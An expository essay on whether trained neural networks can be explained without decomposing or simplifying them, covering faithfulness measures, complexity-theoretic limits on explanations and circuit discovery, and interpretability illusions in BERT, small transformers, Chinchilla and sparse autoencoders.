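# Explaining neural networks without reducing them to simple parts or simple stories

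## What would it mean to explain a network without simplifying it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs the function on example data and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the outputs are good enough. No programmer decides how the finished network does its task, so researchers have to study it after training to find out, much as a biologist studies an organism. This study is called interpretability. In its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for the steps inside the network that cause its outputs.

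To explain a trained network, researchers tend to break it into parts, keep the few that seem to matter, and describe those in terms a person can follow. This process loses some information about the network, which raises the question of whether one could explain a network without that loss.

Someone who has a network's file can read every weight, rerun every step and get the same numbers each time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who could see every particle and move it at will, but they write that complete knowledge of the parts has not brought an understanding of the system. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that people understand the code that trains a network far better than the network it produces. For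 example, a medical network's several million weights, together with a scan, completely determine its output, but a doctor who asks why the network flagged the scan will not feel that a printout of those weights answers the question.

### A network small enough to print

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, so it outputs 3 for both 3 and −3. One such network has two inner units and four weights.

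h₁ = max(0, x)  h₂ = max(0, −x)  output = h₁ + h₂

The input weights are 1 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, and both output weights are 1. Each unit replaces any negative result with zero. An activation is the number a unit computes for a given input. For example, when x is −3, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 3 and the output is 3. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change with the input.

A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or task. Here an activation above zero in h₂ stands for "the input is negative", so the feature corresponds to a single unit. In larger networks features generally don't correspond to single units, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers take to carry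 out one task. The path from the input through h₂ to the output is a circuit for negative numbers. In an image classifier, a circuit might combine features for windows, wheels and car bodies to detect cars.

To find features spread over many units, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers who use one assume from the start that features add up linearly and that only a few are active at a time.

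### Two complaints in one word

People who call an explanation reductive may be complaining about either of two things. One is that the explanation is decompositional, meaning that it accounts for a network through its parts and how they interact. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe the procedure for this, which they borrow from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks what the system does into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a particular part, and recomposition builds the system back up from the parts.

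The other complaint is that the explanation is simplifying, meaning that it leaves out or approximates some of what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a network has too many possible inputs for a description of its behaviour to list every case, so the description either skips large regions of the input or describes them only coarsely. For the absolute-value network, "It returns its input" is exactly right for positive numbers but leaves out the negative ones. "Between −1 and 1, it returns about one half" covers that whole range but is inexact for nearly every value.

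Either complaint can hold without the other:

| | Simplifies | Does not simplify |
|---|---|---|
| **Decomposes** | A circuit diagram. *Small network:* "h₂ handles the negative numbers", with h₁ left off | A full formal account. *Small network:* a proof, unit by unit, that h₁ + h₂ equals the absolute value for every x |
| **Does not decompose** | A single "honesty direction". *Small network:* "it returns its input" | A rerun of the network. *Small network:* enter −3, read off 3 |

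An honesty direction is a line through a language model's activation space, chosen so that honest and dishonest statements fall towards opposite ends. Measuring where a statement falls on that line reduces thousands of activations to one number, without assigning a role to any individual part of the network.

The rerun needs a qualification. If someone writes down every activation along the way, the record does mention parts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), counts such a trace as a causal-mechanistic explanation. What the trace lacks is any assignment of jobs. It has a 0 for h₁ and a 3 for h₂ and nothing about what either unit is for, so by Kästner and Crook's standard nobody has decomposed anything yet. In the small network the same corner of the table also holds the formula |x|, which is exact for every input, makes no mention of parts and takes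 up three characters. (Whether a capable network could have so short an exact description is a much harder question.)

From here on, a non-reductive explanation means one that avoids decomposing the network, simplifying it, or both. The distinction matters because wanting to understand the whole network is not by itself a reason to avoid studying its parts. Kästner and Crook propose using decomposition to achieve what they call holistic explainability, meaning insight into how a system's overall organisation produces its behaviour. Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. If a paper label reading "phone" is stuck on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing did not reveal this problem. Highlighting the label as the decisive part of the picture does not help much either, because it does not explain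 why the label outweighs the fruit. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and written text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

### Five ways to score an explanation

Behavioural faithfulness is how closely an explanation predicts the network's outputs. If f is the network and g the explanation, one measure that Erasmus and colleagues give is the squared deviation, ∫(f(x) − g(x))² dx, taken over the inputs of interest. Suppose the network returns the absolute value of its input, and the inputs run from −1 to 1. The explanation "it returns its input" has a deviation of 4/3, all of it from the negative inputs. The explanation "it returns one half" has a deviation of only 1/6, although it is exactly right at just two points and the first explanation is exactly right on half the range. Ranking them by the share of inputs they get exactly right would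 reverse the order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that somebody also has to choose the metric that defines precision.

Explanatory faithfulness concerns the steps between input and output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E explanatorily faithful to a model M, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations sᵢ that E gives for each layer i closely match M's actual activations xᵢ. Suppose someone explains the small network by claiming that it squares its input and then takes the square root. Since √(x²) = |x|, this explanation predicts every output correctly. But for an input of −3, it gives an intermediate value of 9, where the network has 0 and 3. Testing outputs on the intact network can't expose this mistake, but changing its internal activations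 can. Setting h₂ to zero makes the network return 0 for −3, which the squaring explanation gives no reason to expect.

The definition assumes that a trained network contains a definite set of steps for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these steps the network's "ur-explanation" and argue that it would be close to miraculous for networks to predict new cases so well without such structure. Someone who regards networks as black boxes can only compare an explanation's outputs with the network's.

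Completeness is how much of the network's behaviour or internals the explanation covers. "It returns its input" is perfectly faithful where it applies, but it applies to only half the number line. Erasmus and colleagues would call it local relative to the full rule, because it explains a subset of the cases that the full rule does. A trace of one run is even more uneven in its coverage, since it gets every internal step right but only for one input.

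Description length is the number of bits or characters needed to write an explanation down. A ResNet-18, a standard eighteen-layer image classifier, has about eleven million weights. Listing them all at 32 bits each takes about 350 million bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation fit for a human reader should be far shorter, and that its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and not depend on the number of inputs.

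A short explanation can still be hard to understand, so cognitive load, the demand that an explanation makes on a reader's working memory, needs its own measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the document inside it but does not obviously give anyone more understanding. Even two explanations with exactly the same content can differ in cognitive load. Erasmus and colleagues compare this to language, where a reader who understands an English sentence may not understand its exact equivalent in another language.

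### Too complex to explain, or too complex to understand?

A network's list of weights is complete and exact, but very long and nearly unreadable. Erasmus and colleagues argue that it can still serve as an explanation. They start from how philosophers of science have analysed explanation in general, as something to be explained, something that does the explaining, and a process that connects the two. They then take four well-known accounts of that process and check whether added complexity could ever stop an explanation from meeting their requirements.

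On Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account, an explanation is a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a law. For example, a steel ball's movement across a table can be explained by the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet near. If we replace that law with a long list of more detailed laws that jointly entail it, and add the friction of the table and the starting distance, the premises become tedious, but the conclusion still follows, so we still have an explanation. The same holds for causal and mechanistic accounts, since a mechanism with ten thousand more parts is still a mechanism. On the statistical account, further facts may change the probability of the outcome but not the kind of inference. Erasmus and colleagues use the term "indefeasibility thesis" for the general claim that adding complexity to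 the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable.

They then apply the thesis to a ResNet-18 that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms and that agreed with expert readers on 77% of test images across four grades. On their view, one of its classifications can be explained by listing the architecture, every weight, the pixel values of the image and the rule that the most probable class wins, because the classification follows from these. They argue that complexity doesn't prevent this explanation but can prevent people from understanding the classification. Understanding requires an explanation and something more that depends on the person, so an engineer may understand the classification when a radiologist does not. Their remedy is interpretation, by which they mean turning one explanation into another that a given reader finds easier to understand.

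Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis is "either trivial or false". Páez argues that it is trivial if "explanation" just means the causes themselves, known or unknown, and false if it means a true text that somebody could write down. One reason Páez gives is that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would perform equally well. This reason is unconvincing because, even if the training data doesn't single out one setting, the network on the disk has one, and anyone with the file can read it.

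Páez has a better point about laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and a description of a trained network is a long conjunction of particular facts about particular weights. Even four weights determine the output for infinitely many inputs, which a summary of past cases could not do, but a description that covers one network and implies nothing about any other is an odd sort of law. This objection applies only to the deductive account, because explanations by causes and mechanisms do not require laws.

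Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* adds Philip Kitcher's account of explanation to the original four. For Kitcher, a set of arguments explains to the degree that it derives many kinds of phenomena from few patterns of premises, as Newton's mechanics does for planets, projectiles and tides. Complexity therefore counts directly against an explanation. The breast-tissue classifier needs a vast number of premises and yields conclusions only about breast tissue, so Prasetya concludes that it is not explainable on Kitcher's account. In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede that the list of weights unifies very little, but they reply that unification measures whole bodies of theory and that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. This reply saves the thesis, but the list still lacks something close to what people want from an explanation, which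 is a few premises that account for many phenomena.

The most direct opposition comes from those who think that something nobody understands is not an explanation. *Explainable AI in medicine* argues that accurate and relevant information fails to explain if the person receiving it cannot understand it. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, report that researchers increasingly treat explainability as relative to context, audience and purpose. Erasmus and colleagues reply that, although many philosophers accept that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it, it does not follow that having an explanation requires understanding. This is correct, and it removes one argument for the pragmatic view without refuting the view. In ordinary English, an explanation *of* a classification can exist even if nobody reads it, but nobody has explained the classification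 *to* a radiologist until the radiologist understands.

When judging explanations, it is more useful to assess accuracy and understandability separately than to settle which of them defines the word "explanation". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology separates them in its principles for explainable AI. As *The Right to Explanation in AI* describes, one principle requires the explanation to accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion, and another requires that the intended recipient understand it. The printout of weights is accurate, but the radiologist can't understand it. A better-written account could fix that without losing accuracy, provided that a short enough one exists.

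## Can a capable network have a short and exact explanation?

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that three rules, applied in order of importance, are enough for unbeatable play. They contrast this with the board game Go. People have long tried to explain good Go play in instruction books, mostly without success, and nobody knows a compact way to judge at a glance how good a position is. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules of good Go as heavy-tailed, meaning that after someone has written down any small number of them, the missing rules would still improve play a great deal.

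Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of any network that matches people across many tasks, because much of what people know has no pattern. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and appear in a famous song about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a description of what an adult knows about balloons has to list them one by one. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that performs as well as they do has to hold something comparable in its weights. Short models do work where the world is simple, and Lillicrap and Kording cite the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns.

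Some of their evidence shows only what people had managed by 2019, and a cleverer method might do better. Researchers had shrunk image classifiers by training small networks to imitate large ones, but could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were unreadable.

A short program could describe perfect play in Go exactly, by trying every legal continuation to the end and picking the best move. The rules of the game fit on a page, and the program would not be much longer. But nobody can run it, because there are too many possible games. Lillicrap and Kording put even the reasonably probable ones at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Go lacks a short description only if the description has to evaluate a position quickly, which is why they speak of "instantaneous valuation". With balloons, the problem is missing information, which more computing time would not supply.

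A network might have no short and exact explanation because it contains too much information, or it might have one that takes too long to use. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers look for a proof that a network trained on complex tasks is beyond understanding. There is now a proof about the first possibility.

### A lower bound on exact explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that a network cannot perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both short enough for a person to read and completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a computer, given the explanation and interpretation rules fixed in advance, can calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. A label such as "network 7", in a numbered list of all the world's networks, fails this test because it identifies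 a network but nobody could compute the network's outputs from it.

Their measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The string 01 repeated a million times has very low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can print it. The conditional version, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that prints the answer y given the question x.

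Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to y when asked x, and let e be a completely faithful explanation of how it responds to x. Then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term is the log-loss, which is zero if the network gives y a probability of 1 and rises by one bit each time that probability halves. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes, which is 7 for plain ASCII text. The third term is a small correction. The constant c depends on the programming language and the interpretation rules, but not on the network, question or answer. It is negative, so it loosens the bound. The inequality also holds on average over all questions and answers, and Suzuki and Wang draw their conclusion from the average.

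The proof turns an explanation into a program. Suppose Anna wants to send Ben the answer y, and Ben already has the question and the explanation, from which he can compute the probability of every possible answer. They both divide a line from 0 to 1 into consecutive stretches, one for each answer, with lengths equal to the answers' probabilities. Anna then identifies y by sending a binary fraction that falls inside its stretch. Longer stretches need fewer digits, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 needs only about three. Suzuki and Wang's version of the code never takes more than four digits beyond the log-loss.

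The explanation, Anna's digits and a fixed decoding routine together form a program that prints y when it receives x. C(y|x) is by definition the length of the shortest such program, so it can't exceed the length of this one, which gives the inequality. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation stops and Anna's digits begin.

Suppose a question has one fixed answer that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can print, and a network gives this answer with probability 1. The log-loss is zero, so 7|e| + 2 log₂(7|e| + 1) must be at least 10,000 if we ignore the constant, and the explanation needs about 1,425 characters. Lowering the network's probability for the right answer barely shortens the explanation. If the probability is one in a million, the log-loss is about 20 bits and the explanation can be three characters shorter. Halving the explanation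 would require a probability of around 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so low that the network would in effect never give the right answer.

### Where the theorem has force

At 238 words a minute, the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use, a person can read 1,425 characters in about a minute and twenty seconds. That text is about as long as the answer itself, since 10,000 bits of ASCII is some 1,430 characters. A program can always print an answer by containing it, so C(y|x) never exceeds the length of the answer by more than a constant. The minimum length that the theorem sets for an explanation of one answer is therefore never much longer than the answer. For a classifier that sorts mammograms into four grades, the bound is trivial because each answer takes only two bits, and a Go move takes at most nine bits.

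The theorem becomes an obstacle when one explanation has to cover many answers. Suzuki and Wang define inputs and outputs so broadly that a million questions can count as one input and a million answers as one output. C(y|x) is then the length of the shortest program that answers the whole list. If the answers are unrelated facts like the balloon example, no common rule produces them, and the program grows with the list. A million unrelated answers of 10,000 bits each total ten billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night would read about four billion bits a year, so an exact explanation of all those answers would take two and a half years to read. At the same rate, it would take fourteen years to read the weights of a small language model with seven billion parameters stored at 8 bits each.

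A network that stores many unrelated facts therefore cannot have a short and exact explanation, whatever method is used to look for one. The proof applies to explanations in any form, including circuit diagrams, prose and computer code. It also applies to explanations of the network's internal steps, because the output can be defined to include internal activations.

How long an explanation must be also depends on what the reader already knows, which the inequality includes in the constant c. The interpretation rules can contain information of their own, and c becomes more negative as they get longer. If they include the megabyte or so that an English speaker knows about English, c lowers the bound by at least eight million bits, and a single 10,000-bit answer no longer sets any minimum length for the explanation. Similarly, an explanation of a network's answers about balloons doesn't need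 to tell an adult what balloons are made of. An explanation has to supply only what the network contains and the reader lacks, but that is still likely to be a lot for a system that has absorbed far more text than any person could read.

Chance also weakens the bound. Suppose the right response to a question is a fresh record of 10,000 coin flips. A typical record has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 10,000 bits, but even the best possible network gives it a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the log-loss accounts for all 10,000 bits and none are left to explain. "Each flip is heads half the time" is a short and exact explanation. At the other extreme, C(y|x) is tiny for answers that follow from a short rule, such as the first million digits of pi. Answers that are long, fixed and patternless fall between these extremes, and Suzuki and Wang show that for them the gap between Kolmogorov complexity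 and unavoidable chance can be arbitrarily large.

A complicated world is not enough to force a long explanation either. Suzuki and Wang start with a simple set of probabilities and shift a tiny amount from one outcome to another that only an enormous program can write out. An exact description of the resulting world has to identify that outcome, so it is enormous too. But a network that ignores the shift has a short exact explanation and a nearly perfect score. They therefore measure complexity by the individual answers the network has to get right, not by the world as a whole.

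They hypothesize that everyday language is complex in their sense. Nobody can check this directly, because no general method computes Kolmogorov complexity. They argue from history that programs generated text badly until very large models arrived, which suggests that no short program could do it well. This evidence is indirect, but the balloon facts also support the hypothesis, and it is hard to see what short rule could produce the contents of an encyclopaedia.

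The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only complete explanations. An explanation that gets one probability in a billion slightly wrong is outside it, and Suzuki and Wang leave nearly faithful explanations to future work. They nonetheless advise that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. This is sensible advice, but the theorem does not show how much a slightly incomplete explanation loses.

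The theorem also applies to the simplified explanation itself. If the explanation is precise enough to yield probabilities, it is a small predictor and a completely faithful explanation of itself. Suppose the network with the 10,000-bit answer has a simplified explanation of 200 characters, or 1,400 bits. Again ignoring the constant, the explanation's log-loss on that answer is at least about 8,580 bits, so anyone who relied on it would essentially never predict the answer word for word. It could still correctly predict that the answer will be in French, or that it will contain no medical advice. Measurement is needed to find out how much accuracy it loses on questions people care about.

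### A short explanation can be too slow to use

Suzuki and Wang measure an explanation's length and ignore its running time, so by their measure the Go program that tries every continuation is an excellent explanation of perfect play. Some short descriptions are useless for prediction because the process they describe is computationally irreducible, meaning that its outcome cannot be found faster than by running it. A well-known candidate is rule 30, a pattern made of rows of black and white cells. Each new cell depends on the three cells above it. It is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. That is the entire rule, but nobody has found a way to tell what the millionth row looks like without working through the rows before it.

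Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who coined the term, thinks that machine learning produces processes of this kind. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he replaced neural networks with rule arrays, which are simple enough to draw. A rule array is a grid of black and white cells in which each row determines the next. One of two fixed rules decides the colour of each cell, and the choices of rule across the grid correspond to a network's weights. To train the array, Wolfram changed the rule at one randomly chosen position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

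Wolfram first trained an array to make the pattern grown from a single black cell die out after exactly 50 steps. Training succeeded easily, and different runs found quite different solutions. Most looked like a tangle that happened to stop at the right moment. A person can solve this task by placing a single copy of the second rule in the right spot, but training did not usually find that solution. In another task, the position of a black cell in the top row represented a number, and the array had to move the cell to the position representing the output of a function that jumps between 0 and 1. After 50,000 attempted changes, the array came close to computing the function, but Wolfram again could not identify a mechanism.

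For small logical functions of two or three inputs, Wolfram could search exhaustively for the smallest array that computes each one. These arrays are short and exact descriptions of the functions, but they looked random. For one function, he also built an array by hand from its algebraic formula. It was readable because each part corresponds to a part of the formula, but it was considerably larger than both the smallest array and the arrays that training found.

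Wolfram concludes that we should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of what a trained system does, even though anyone can trace its every step. But he says every irreducible process contains what he calls pockets of reducibility, which are aspects that follow a short rule. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas obey simple laws, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. In machine learning, he mentions the smooth training curves of large systems. He is unsure whether such pockets will include anything people want to know about how the system handles information.

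Wolfram's pictures suggest irreducibility but do not establish it. He infers it from how complicated the arrays look, and he does not prove that any trained array lacks a shortcut. The arrays are also tiny, and training them by random changes is cruder than the calculus-based methods that real networks use. He tried a method closer to those, making whichever single change helped most at each step. Starting from a uniform array, this method reached the target lifetime slowly but in a very orderly way. On the number task, it got stuck. How readable the result is may therefore depend on the training method as well as the task, and findings from one method may not carry over to another.

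Whether irreducibility is a problem also depends on what someone wants to predict. An ordinary network produces an output in a fixed number of steps, usually within a fraction of a second, so anyone who wants to know what it does with one input can run it. The problem arises when someone wants to know about inputs nobody has tried, or about a long series of actions. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, addresses the second case. It argues that an AI system and its environment form one complex process, much like an ecosystem, and that the most efficient way to predict the system in detail is to run it in that environment. Coarse predictions are still possible. An ecologist may be able to predict roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap.

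A commenter on the essay argued that coarse predictions can be the important ones, and that details inside the network can support them. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, without running it. But someone who found out that it searches ahead and rates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win could predict that it will beat most opponents. The author agreed that detailed prediction is hopeless and remained somewhat pessimistic about coarse prediction. The commenter's argument is stronger, because the irreducibility of a process's details does not show that any particular coarse fact about it is unpredictable.

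The gas laws are still a poor guide to where such facts will be found. Lillicrap and Kording observe that averages work for a gas because its atoms are alike and interchangeable and keep no lasting trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of an animal's whole life. The units of a trained network are more like brain cells than gas atoms. The AlphaZero prediction rests on the fact that training pushed the whole system towards winning, not on averaging.

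### How hard is it to find a small circuit?

Even if a network contains a small part that does some job exactly, someone still has to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) treat this task as a set of precise search problems, which they call queries, and study how fast the required computation grows with network size. They study multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of layered network.

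Their central idea is the sufficient circuit, a subset of the network's units that gives the same output as the full network when all the other units are removed. In the two-unit network that computes absolute values, the unit h₂ is a sufficient circuit for the input −3, but only the two units together are sufficient for all inputs. Two units have four subsets, which are easy to check. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about forty trillion years.

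Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, whether the circuit has to work for one input or for every input. So is finding the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output. A method that quickly solved every case of an NP-hard problem would also give quick solutions to thousands of other problems, including ones in scheduling and logic, for which nobody has found a fast method. The difficulty generally remains even if the search is limited to small circuits or only has to find a circuit close to the smallest. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, reported that basic circuit-finding queries are infeasible to answer "even approximately".

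Some queries are easy to answer. One is to find units that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another, such as photographs with and without dogs. A researcher can do this by running each example once and checking every unit. Another is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it cannot do without. If a network's hundred units were removed one after another, it would work at the start and fail by the end, so at some point removing a single unit must break it. A researcher can find such a unit, and the circuit that needs it, in about seven tests by testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. This guarantee is weak because the other units in the circuit may all be useless.

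The exact search can be hard even for simple networks. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of units needed in a network with two inner layers is NP-hard, even if the network takes in one number and puts out one number. The units replace negative results with zero, as in the absolute-value network. For biological circuits, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that finding the smallest set of neurons that still produces a behaviour belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be even harder.

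The 2020 proof's method also shows the limits of such results. It starts from a logical formula of a notoriously difficult type and builds a circuit from it. Two neurons are enough to produce the behaviour if the formula is false, but at least three are needed if it is true. Anyone who could always find the smallest set of neurons could therefore decide whether any such formula is true. The hard circuits in this proof are built to encode logical formulas, and nothing in the proof implies that a network trained on photographs or text resembles them.

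The history of training is a reason not to read too much into worst cases. Blum and Rivest proved decades ago that training a network with just two inner units is NP-hard. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights, because they don't need the best possible weights and their data are not built to defeat them. Finding circuits may also prove easier in practice than in the worst case. But the hardness results do rule out a fast general method that is guaranteed to return the smallest circuit of any network, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. A researcher who claims that a particular circuit is the smallest therefore needs evidence about that circuit, and can't appeal to the method that found it.

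In practice it may be enough to have a circuit from which no single unit can be removed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that provably find such locally minimal circuits. For one input, a simple procedure is enough. It goes through the units in turn, deletes each one the circuit doesn't need, and repeats until a full pass deletes nothing. With a hundred units this takes at most about 5,000 runs of the network. When the circuit has to work for every possible input, each test is a hard problem. The resulting circuit can also be much larger than necessary. If a network has two separate routes to the same output, one through two units and the other through fifty, the procedure may delete one of the two units first. It then has to keep all fifty of the others, and returns a circuit that is exact for that input but twenty-five times larger than it needs to be.

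## What do simplified accounts of real networks leave out?

Researchers explaining a real language model rarely look for an exact circuit. Instead, they build an approximate account and check how well it predicts what the network does. Such an account can fall short in three ways. It may fail on rare cases that nobody tested. It may leave out many contributions that are each too small to mention but that add up. Or the network may contain structure that the explanation has no terms for, just as a list of pitches has no way to show how loudly to play them. These problems need different remedies. Testing on more varied inputs helps with rare cases, but it doesn't supply the missing terms.

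### A unit whose meaning changed with the dataset

BERT is a language model Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to work out what individual units in its final layer respond to by collecting the sentences that activated each unit most strongly. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In those from novels, characters took documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the unit and had no reason to doubt it.

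To check whether unit 221 was unusual, the team took about 625,000 sentences from four collections. They looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held a unit's top sentences or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences but in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

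In BERT, random weighted combinations of units seemed meaningful about as often as single units did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together and each dataset fills its own region, so the sentences in a dataset that most strongly activate almost any unit tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. The team also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning across datasets, and advised researchers to check any proposed meaning on several of them.

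### Simplified networks that fail on new inputs

A label such as "song meanings" makes only vague predictions. A stricter test is to turn the explanation into a simplified network that runs and compare its outputs with the original's. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to transformers, the type of network that BERT and most later language models use. A transformer processes text in pieces called tokens, and parts called attention heads copy information from one token to another. Each head computes a query for the token it copies to and a key for each token it could copy from, both of which are lists of numbers. The head copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query.

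In one study, the main task was to close nested brackets. After "([]", the only closing bracket that fits is ")", because "(" is the latest opening bracket without a partner. The researchers trained two-layer networks on 200,000 strings with twenty types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the networks by keeping only the directions along which the queries and keys varied most. With four directions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. On strings nested deeper than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

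The directions kept in the simplified network captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These may be enough for familiar strings, but the original network relied on finer distinctions for new ones. Another simplification forced the attention head to copy only from the best match. This version agreed with the original except on the most deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified explanation can therefore make a network look either worse or better at handling new inputs than it is.

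The same problem appeared in four-layer networks that Friedman and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Java programs. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the networks' predictions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the program. After they simplified it, predictions of repeated words matched the original 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on unseen languages. Agreement was no lower on Java code with deeper nesting, however. These networks are tiny by current standards, but simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors than simplifying one head.

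Choosing the directions using a wider range of inputs would help if the original sample was too narrow, but not if a feature matters a lot and hardly changes the activations. Suppose one direction in a network takes the values 10 and −10, and another takes the values 0.5 and −0.5, each half the time. Dropping the weaker direction loses only 0.25% of the total variance, but it loses all the information that direction carried. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a real example from a small network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept only the two strongest directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

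### Thousands of small contributions

In 2023 it was unclear whether methods developed on small networks would work on large ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried them on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. They studied how the network, when answering multiple-choice questions, gets from the text of the right answer to the letter beside it. They did not study how it identifies the right answer.

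A transformer's score for each possible next token is a sum of contributions, apart from a common scaling factor. In Chinchilla, these come from 5,120 attention heads and 80 blocks of ordinary units, one block per layer. Lieberum and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, 45 of these 5,200 parts supplied 80% of the total contribution to the correct letter's score. When they copied the activations of those 45 parts from a run on one question into a run on another, the network mostly gave the first question's correct letter.

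The other 20% came from many parts with small effects, and this total excludes parts that consistently counted against the correct letter. These small effects make little difference when the main parts strongly favour one answer, but together they can decide a close call. If the 45 parts favour B over C by 0.3 points and the rest jointly favour C by 0.4, the short explanation predicts the wrong letter. Researchers who tried to use compact explanations to prove guarantees about small networks had a similar problem, because individually negligible errors added up in the proofs.

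The team also tried to explain the most important heads, which attend to the letter beside the correct answer. They reduced the queries and keys to three directions without losing performance on questions labelled A to D. They guessed that these directions stand for a position in a list, such as "second item". Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference, which is consistent with their guess. But when they replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance they should have, so some of what the heads use is apparently specific to the letters A to D. The team wrote the heads' operation as six lines of readable code, but cautioned that names in it such as "item number" are only a first approximation, which might fail on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

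### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

By 2024 many researchers had moved from single units and heads to the features that sparse autoencoders find. Whatever an autoencoder fails to rebuild of an activation vector x from its list of features is its error:

error(x) = x − reconstruction(x)

Larger autoencoders make smaller errors, but earlier measurements suggested that the error levels off above zero no matter how many features the autoencoder has. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what this error contains, using autoencoders for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and for Meta's Llama 3.1.

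A linear formula, which predicts each number in the error as a fixed weighted sum of the activations, accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. It would have failed if the error were pure noise. A similar formula predicted the error's size much better. Large and small autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same tokens.

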